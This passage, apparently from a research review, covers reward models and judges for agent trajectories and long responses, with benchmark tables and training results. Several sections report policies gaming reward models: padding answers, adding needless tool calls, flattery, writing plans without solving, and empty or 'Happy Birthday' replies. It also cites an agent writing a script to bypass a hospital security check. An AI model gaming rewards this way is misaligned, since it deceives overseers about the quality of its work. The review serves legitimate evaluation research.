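- recovering from tool errors or empty results
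- handling requests for which the tools are irrelevant or unavailable
- refusing unsafe requests

Six language models, including Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, generated 70% of the trajectories by attempting the same tasks with the same tools. Another 22% are altered versions of existing trajectories. To make a near miss, a model changes the user-facing text of a high-scoring trajectory but keeps the tool calls and outputs. The new text might rely on an outdated constraint. Fixed rules produced the remaining 8% by inserting errors such as a budget mistake or a pointless repeat of a failed call.

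A panel of language models then scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, using a rubric for its kind of situation, and the median score became the label. A further review handled ties, large disagreements and conflicts over serious faults, and Wang and colleagues discarded any trajectories that remained unclear. They paired stronger trajectories with weaker ones, keeping some pairs only one point apart, and limited differences in length and style that could reveal which was better. A model then compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and the researchers kept the pair only if the model's choice agreed with the scores. The paper describes three judges per trajectory but lists only two judging models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

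Two people also judged which trajectory was better in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety, which shows that people can apply the rubrics consistently. These figures don't measure how often the two people agreed with the panel, whose labels the benchmark treats as correct.

Some labels depend on small differences. In one planning pair, both agents correctly solve a series of sums and equations, but one loses a point for adding 5, 10 and 15 a second time. In another pair, a user asks about storms in Tampa Bay, and the agents have only tools for finding wallpaper. Both wrongly offer to look up the weather with other tools, but the rejected one also asks which weather website the user prefers, which suggests that it can browse the web.

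### How accurate the evaluators were

Wang and colleagues tested three types of evaluator. Scalar reward models scored each trajectory separately. Generative reward models and general-purpose language models received both trajectories in a pair together, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the one that came first. For eight of the 21 evaluators, the table shows the percentage of pairs each judged correctly. The average gives equal weight to seven groups of pairs, four of them for planning.

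| Evaluator | Type | Average | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361) | Safety refusal (51) | Irrelevant or missing tools (275) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General model | 69.96 | 68.77 | 73.75 | 55.88 | 63.73 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 69.21 | 65.03 | 69.78 | 58.53 | 66.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 69.07 | 47.53 | 67.31 | 78.43 | 75.55 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 68.54 | 45.82 | 69.39 | 84.80 | 69.73 |
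| Qwen3, 30B | General model | 66.75 | 64.66 | 74.93 | 40.69 | 57.82 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 66.46 | 61.44 | 75.35 | 56.86 | 65.45 |
| RRM, 32B | Generative | 66.45 | 62.10 | 67.15 | 60.30 | 61.15 |
| QRM-Gemma-2, 27B | Scalar | 52.78 | 49.08 | 49.26 | 54.90 | 56.85 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average, but its lead means little because nine evaluators finished within 1.5 points of each other and, with groups this small, an average has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. The scalar INF-ORM model was one of the nine, so a model that scores trajectories one at a time can compete with a judge that compares them directly. Size alone doesn't explain INF-ORM's result, because the 27-billion-parameter scalar model was close to chance in most groups. All of these evaluators predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures don't measure how well the best current judges perform.

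The differences between groups are more informative. GPT-5 picked the better response in 84.8% of safety pairs but was slightly below chance on hard multi-turn planning. The six scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on safety. The safety group has only 51 pairs, so the standard error is about 7 points and none of the six was clearly better than guessing. The scalar models did much better on error recovery, where error messages in the log give explicit clues.

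GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same model families as the panel that produced the labels. This may have helped them in the safety and tool-relevance groups, which they led, but it evidently didn't help with hard planning.

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, with several evaluators scoring below chance. They don't say how many pairs were that long, but the number is probably small. The longest single trajectory, including its tool descriptions, has 29,622 tokens, so only an input containing both trajectories can exceed 32,000. Even if the longest preferred and longest rejected trajectories were paired, only three of the seven groups could contain a pair that long. Pairs in those three groups average between about 8,700 and 13,100 tokens, depending on the group. If only ten pairs exceeded 32,000 tokens, an evaluator with a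 true accuracy of 60% would score below 50% on them about one time in six.

Results by number of turns also cast doubt on a general collapse. On trajectories with more than 30 turns, the general models averaged 65.8%, up from 60.2% on those with one to five turns, while the scalar models fell to 52.0%. Length in tokens and length in turns may cause different problems, since two logs with long tool outputs can fill a judge's input even if the agent made few decisions.

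### Errors that recur

In the tool-relevance group, many evaluators favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. A policy trained on such scores could raise its reward by adding pointless calls. Evaluators made a similar mistake with error recovery, often rewarding an agent for retrying a failed call even if it repeated exactly the same request.

Weaker evaluators also commonly overlooked new instructions that the user gave during the task and gave credit for completing the original plan, as in the hotel example. A scorer therefore needs both access to the full record and the ability to recognise which earlier instructions no longer apply.

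Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators often failed to penalise a violation that came after a long run of harmless help. In one trajectory, an agent spends many turns helping a hospital team with a checklist and a faulty dashboard before the user asks for a script to disable a security check that requires a supervisor's badge. The preferred agent declines and suggests asking for an emergency exception, while the rejected one writes the script. Evaluators also tended to prefer an agent that claimed to lack the right tool over one that refused because the request was unsafe, even though the first agent might comply once it had the tool.

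Despite these errors, the better evaluators were useful for choosing among an agent's attempts. Wang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent make four attempts at each task in a separate tool-use benchmark. Choosing an attempt at random scored 49.32, and always choosing the best one would have scored 61.47. Qwen-Plus reached 55.14, almost half of the possible gain, and Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 52.13. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was barely better than random, at 49.41. Selection only requires picking out the best of a few attempts, and Wang and colleagues warn that the same judges would probably be less reliable at giving absolute scores for reinforcement learning.

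### Agents trained on these scores in 2026

Han and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison for training. They trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning, using either test results alone or test results and the rubric score. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Training | Issues resolved, 4B (%) | Issues resolved, 30B (%) | Tokens per issue, 4B | Tokens per issue, 30B |
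|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 59.2 | | |
| Test results only | 36.2 | 61.1 | 29,800 | 30,600 |
| Test results and rubric score | 38.9 | 63.5 | 26,800 | 27,600 |

The rubric score added 2.7 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one, and reduced token use by about a tenth. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the similar gains at both sizes are better evidence than either gain alone. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on test results alone left it below its starting point, and the rubric version finished only 1.1 points above that starting point.

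Han and colleagues also used the rubric scorer while the agent worked. At each step, the policy proposed several actions, and the scorer rated the trajectory so far with each action added. This raised the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9% and needed about three times as many actions in the software environment. The scorer had learned from finished trajectories, which normally makes its scores for unfinished ones unreliable. The rubric may explain why it still helped, since a scorer can check halfway through whether an agent has opened the right file. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.8 points.

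For data analysis, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with both DataPRM's step scores and the outcome reward. It scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench. On both benchmarks it beat a version trained only on the outcome reward, whose results the paper charts without exact figures. Outcome-only training stopped improving after about 200 steps as the policy's outputs became less varied, while training with step scores continued to improve.

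DataPRM also selected correct answers more often than much larger process models trained on mathematics. With 16 attempts at each of 450 data-analysis tasks, it chose a correct answer for 40.89% of tasks, compared with 29.11% for a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model and 38.00% for majority voting. Running code and using the 0.5 score contributed little to this result. A version that did neither reached 38.89%. Running code raised this to 39.77%, a gain of four tasks, and the 0.5 score added five more. Most of DataPRM's advantage over the mathematics models therefore seems to come from training on data-analysis steps.

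The memory agent in *All-in-One Memory* improved from 55.8 to 61.0 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, where the best rival system scored 58.7. Weakening the reward model's training lowered the result to between 57.9 and 58.8, so the quality of the step scores mattered. The comparison doesn't include the same agent trained only on final answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from scoring the steps. Ren and colleagues obtained consistent gains over strong baselines in search, tool use and automation without step scores, by improving how they used a single final reward to assign credit to each turn. Better credit assignment may therefore provide some of the benefit other systems get from scoring the steps.

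## How accurate reward models are on long responses and under optimisation

A single score for a long response is useful in training only if it reflects faults anywhere in the text and still does so after the policy has learned to raise it. Benchmarks measure how well scores match quality on a fixed set of responses. Only training a policy against the scores shows whether they still match quality under optimisation.

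### Long-form RewardBench

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on responses that average about 3,000 tokens. Its five tasks are open questions from Quora, question answering from retrieved passages, chat, writing, and mathematical reasoning. The responses come from more than 15 language models.

For the first four tasks, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the responses against them. Huang's team then grouped each chosen response with three lower-graded ones and kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the chosen response to each of the other three. For reasoning, solutions were labelled by an automatic check, and each item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one.

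The grading imitates best-of-N selection. A reward model gets credit only if it ranks the chosen response above all three others, so guessing would score 25% on the first four tasks, 50% on reasoning and about 32% overall.

| Evaluator | Type | Overall | Quora questions | Retrieved passages | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | Scalar | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
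| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 reward model, 70B | Scalar | 74.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 72.7 | 60.2 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

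The standard error of an overall score is about 1.1 points, so there is no clear winner among the top models. The leading model scored 87.5% on the Quora questions, where no model outside its family exceeded 61.1%. Its lead may therefore come from something specific to that task, or from a mistake in the table.

Most scalar models scored near 70% on reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning that generative judges write before their verdict. But the other five generative judges they list scored between 70.3% and 80.1%, which overlaps with the scalar models, so giving a verdict in words does not by itself ensure a higher score.

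The generative judges got these results by choosing among all the candidates at once. When they had to score each response separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 40.8% and GPT-4.1's from 74.6% to 53.1%. They often gave two responses the same score, which the benchmark counts as an error. GRPO normally uses separate scores too, but a tie does less harm there because it only gives both responses the same advantage.

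Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models are much worse at judging long text than text in general, but their figures support this only weakly. INF-ORM scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench, 76.5% on RewardBench 2 and 72.7% on the long-form version. In RewardBench 2, as in the long-form version, the model must pick the best of four responses, but the responses average only about 300 tokens, so most of the drop from 95.1% appears before the responses become long.

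Another weakness is that language models produced most of the benchmark's labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that the benchmark may therefore favour evaluators that share those models' biases. GPT-4o's low score suggests that a judge doesn't automatically benefit from having graded the data, but it doesn't show that the grades match human opinion.

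### One error in a long response

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the position of an error affects how well reward models detect it. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase to make the rejected version, and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place to make the chosen one, keeping the surrounding text identical. They tested about one position for every thousand tokens, which produced 7,200 pairs in total.

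GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as responses grew. It also missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork family lost less accuracy as length increased, but it was clearly more accurate when the error came late in the response.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model favours late text because the two texts in a preference pair share a prompt and differ only after it. The architecture may also contribute, because the model computes the score from its internal state at the last token, so information about an early error has to persist through thousands of tokens of later processing. The test included only one model of each type, so it can't show that all scalar or all generative models behave this way.

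If the pattern in scalar models is general, it is a reason to score long responses in parts. A segment-level model scores each segment as soon as it ends, so every error is near the end of the text processed so far. Huang and colleagues did not include a segment-level model.

They also trained reward models on 30,000 preference pairs, split into four groups by length. Scalar models reached about the same accuracy whichever group they were trained on, while generative models tended to be more accurate when trained on longer text. A developer may therefore be able to use a scalar model on longer responses than those in its training data.

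### Long contexts and expert labels

A short answer can also be hard to judge if it depends on a long document. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, which has contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They first tested four generative judges on pairs of answers. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, the best judge was nearly always right on single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four fell below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths.

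Some results are far worse than random, although Tang and colleagues describe the judgements as near-random. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0% on reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens, which guessing between two answers would almost never produce. The judges often ignored the required output format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Some of the failures therefore came from not producing a valid judgement, which cannot happen with a scalar head.

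To make reliable long training examples, Tang's team had a strong model judge answers using only the relevant passages, then added the discarded passages back to restore the full length. A second round of training rewarded explanations that matched the verdict. Training raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing would score 37.5, so even the best judge was not far above chance on the full benchmark.

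Chen, Dong and colleagues used expert labels for their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, which covers research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of analysis and medical reviews. Its outputs average about 9,250 tokens. They tested prompted language models alone, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both. The best combination of model and condition, Qwen3-Max with references, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%.

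Length alone does not explain these results. When Chen and colleagues split each dataset into quarters by length, accuracy generally fell with length for the surveys, the chains of analysis and one set of research reports. Accuracy peaked in the second quarter for the other research reports, and showed no consistent decline for creative writing or medical reviews. In some tasks, a clear standard mattered more than length. For example, a reference answer raised average accuracy on the chains of analysis from 54.9% to 81.7%.

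Agents' logs combine long inputs with many decisions, and there too the best evaluators in Plan-RewardBench averaged only about 70%.

### Newer judges

Judges have improved since most of these tests. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) compared recent general models with 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed questions in one pass without writing text. On 300 items from RewardBench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right response out of four 88.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 87.8% of the time with reasoning and 82.7% without. The best decision model reached 87.0%.

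Reasoning made more difference when judging correctness. On a separate test with 16 responses per problem, GPT-5.6 ranked a correct response first 74.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% with it. Decision models reached 87.2% to 92.8% when they compared each response with a single reference answer written by GPT-5.6. With Jev, one of these models, this method cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The lower cost makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, where a judge may have to score thousands of responses, but only for tasks where responses can be checked against a reference.

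The cheaper judges are still weak on long inputs. Subramanian reports that even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on these inputs.

### Preference for length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for length is partly justified, but it becomes a bias when the extra text adds nothing. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, tests for this bias by making some wrong answers more elaborate than the right ones. Subramanian found that this lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, by 12.9 points for Jev, and by 15.0 to 33.1 points for the other 13 decision models.

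In one LongJudgeBench example, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The roughly 12,000-token response covered software syntax and general background but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

Long-form RewardBench offers limited protection against this bias. In its four tasks with model-generated labels, the chosen responses are on average 33% to 55% longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model that scored longer text higher would probably beat chance. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that detail is valuable in long answers, but the benchmark can't separate detail from padding.

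During training, a policy can exploit a reward model's bias towards longer responses by writing more. Scoring smaller units of text does not remove this bias. Yin and colleagues used sentence-level rewards, and their policy still produced longer answers.

### Why accuracy on pairs does not predict training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how benchmark scores relate to later use. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N selection.

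Benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about as good as one trained with DPO. The policies were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different language models or were trained on different prompts, even if the reward model's benchmark score was among the highest. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the top model itself.

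Mismatched reward models still chose well in the best-of-16 test, even though the same starting policy wrote the responses. An unfamiliar writing style therefore cannot fully explain the problem, which seems to arise as training changes the policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains why a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may be a poor guide to its accuracy during reinforcement learning. A benchmark measures accuracy on responses from other models to the benchmark's own prompts, whereas during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts.

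Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Suppose one reward model gives four responses 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the responses identically, but the first model's scores have a standard deviation about 30 times as large. With the same drift penalty, the second model would barely change the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, would remove this difference in spread. Malik and colleagues cite research finding that the variance of scores affects RLHF.

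Rare errors matter even more under optimisation. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a useless trick that raises its score by 0.5, and all other responses score about the same. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the trick hardly affects accuracy. Best-of-16 selection would return a response with the trick 1.6% of the time. Under the RLHF objective with β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the trick's odds by e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, so 96% of its responses contain the trick. Training usually stops before this optimum but moves towards it.

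### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. For best-of-N selection, they found that the large model's score approximately followed

d · (a − b · d)

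where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the smaller reward model. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The smaller model's score continues to rise throughout, so it gives no warning.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks of pairwise judgement. When each was used to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy under the same set-up, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A developer could not have predicted which run would fail from either the benchmark scores or the reward.

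### The tokens that reward models score highest and lowest

One way to look for exploitable scores before training is to search for the responses that a reward model scores highest. An exhaustive search is impossible for long responses but feasible for single-token responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

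In one 2-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "felicity" 4.47, near the top of the list. Slurs and words for violent crimes scored below −9, near the bottom, but so did "pathologist" and "blacks". Optimising longer answers showed the same tendency to give low scores to references to some identity groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest this is an unintended effect of training reward models to reject harmful text, in which such references may often appear.

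The rankings differed greatly between models, even those from the same developer. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens. On the original question, they distinguished more finely among positive words than negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this.

The study tests response-level scores, because a single word is a complete answer to this question. It shows that training on whole responses can leave strong associations with individual words, which affect the score even when they have little to do with the question. Models with similar benchmark results can also reward different content, so optimising against them could produce different policies. The scores do not measure how much "pathologist" would lower the score of a 1,000-token answer, where the surrounding text should matter more. They are also not valid token-level rewards, because the Bradley-Terry loss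 does not determine the scores of unfinished text.

### Whether finer scores are harder to game

The argument for finer scores is that they limit the effect of any one trick. Suppose a flattering last sentence raises a response-level score by 1. With GRPO, this also raises the advantage of any false claims earlier in the response. If ten segments have separate scores and advantages, the flattery raises only its own segment's score, and a false claim can still lower the score of another segment.

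But finer scores also give the policy more places to collect reward. If a flattering sentence earns 1 wherever it appears and the training algorithm adds up the segment scores, ten such sentences earn 10. Yin and colleagues' method allows this kind of exploit because its reward model learns from average scores, while PPO maximises their sum. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that each added reward component creates something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to game because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

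Neither argument is conclusive, and no experiment appears to have tested the question directly. Researchers could do so by training a response-level and a segment-level reward model on the same preferences, optimising a policy hard against each, and tracking an independent measure of quality as the reward scores rise.

The closest evidence comes from mathematics. For *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K. It detected errors slightly better than the previous best model on ProcessBench, the usual test of accuracy, but training policies on its scores still led to reward hacking.

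How the step scores were combined made a large difference. Suppose three set-up steps score 0.8 each and a wrong calculation scores −0.5. The sum is 1.9, but stopping before the calculation would raise it to 2.4. With summed scores, policies did learn to write plans without solving the problem, and training collapsed at step 25. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced each step's score rᵢ with

rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

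which gives almost all the weight to the worst step when T is small. With T at 0.1, the four scores in the example become approximately 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The set-up steps are no longer reinforced, because the total reward from any of them onward is about −0.5.

This delayed the gaming until step 270. The policy then began to produce replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so it gives a harmless remark a high score before there is any sign that nothing will follow. Using the minimum step score also favours very short responses, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

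Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The table shows the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
| Final answers, checked on every problem | 48.3 |
| Step scores, weighted towards the worst step | 49.3 |
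| The same step scores, plus final answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3 |

Almost all of the last gain comes from one benchmark of 40 questions, on which the combined version solved nine more. The stability is better evidence for the mixture than the higher average is. Final-answer checks can fail too. In a run with another Qwen model and doubled step rewards, the check began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The study shows that step scores can be gamed, but it has no learned response-level model, so it doesn't show that they are easier to game than one score per response.

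Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Refuse to Richness* that a policy can also game rewards that penalise unsupported claims, by learning to answer less. Rewarding coverage of the points in a rubric produced fuller answers with weaker support. Rewarding support, coverage and relevance together gave the best balance.

Studies that compare scoring units on the same task have measured stability, not whether the policy exploits the reward model. In Xu and colleagues' research-report experiments, document-level training with a drift penalty levelled off at a quality score of about 3.3, while training with section scores reached about 4.3. In the S2T-RLHF paper, Chen and colleagues argue that very fine rewards can amplify the reward model's noise, but they did not test whether the policy had learned to exploit the scores.
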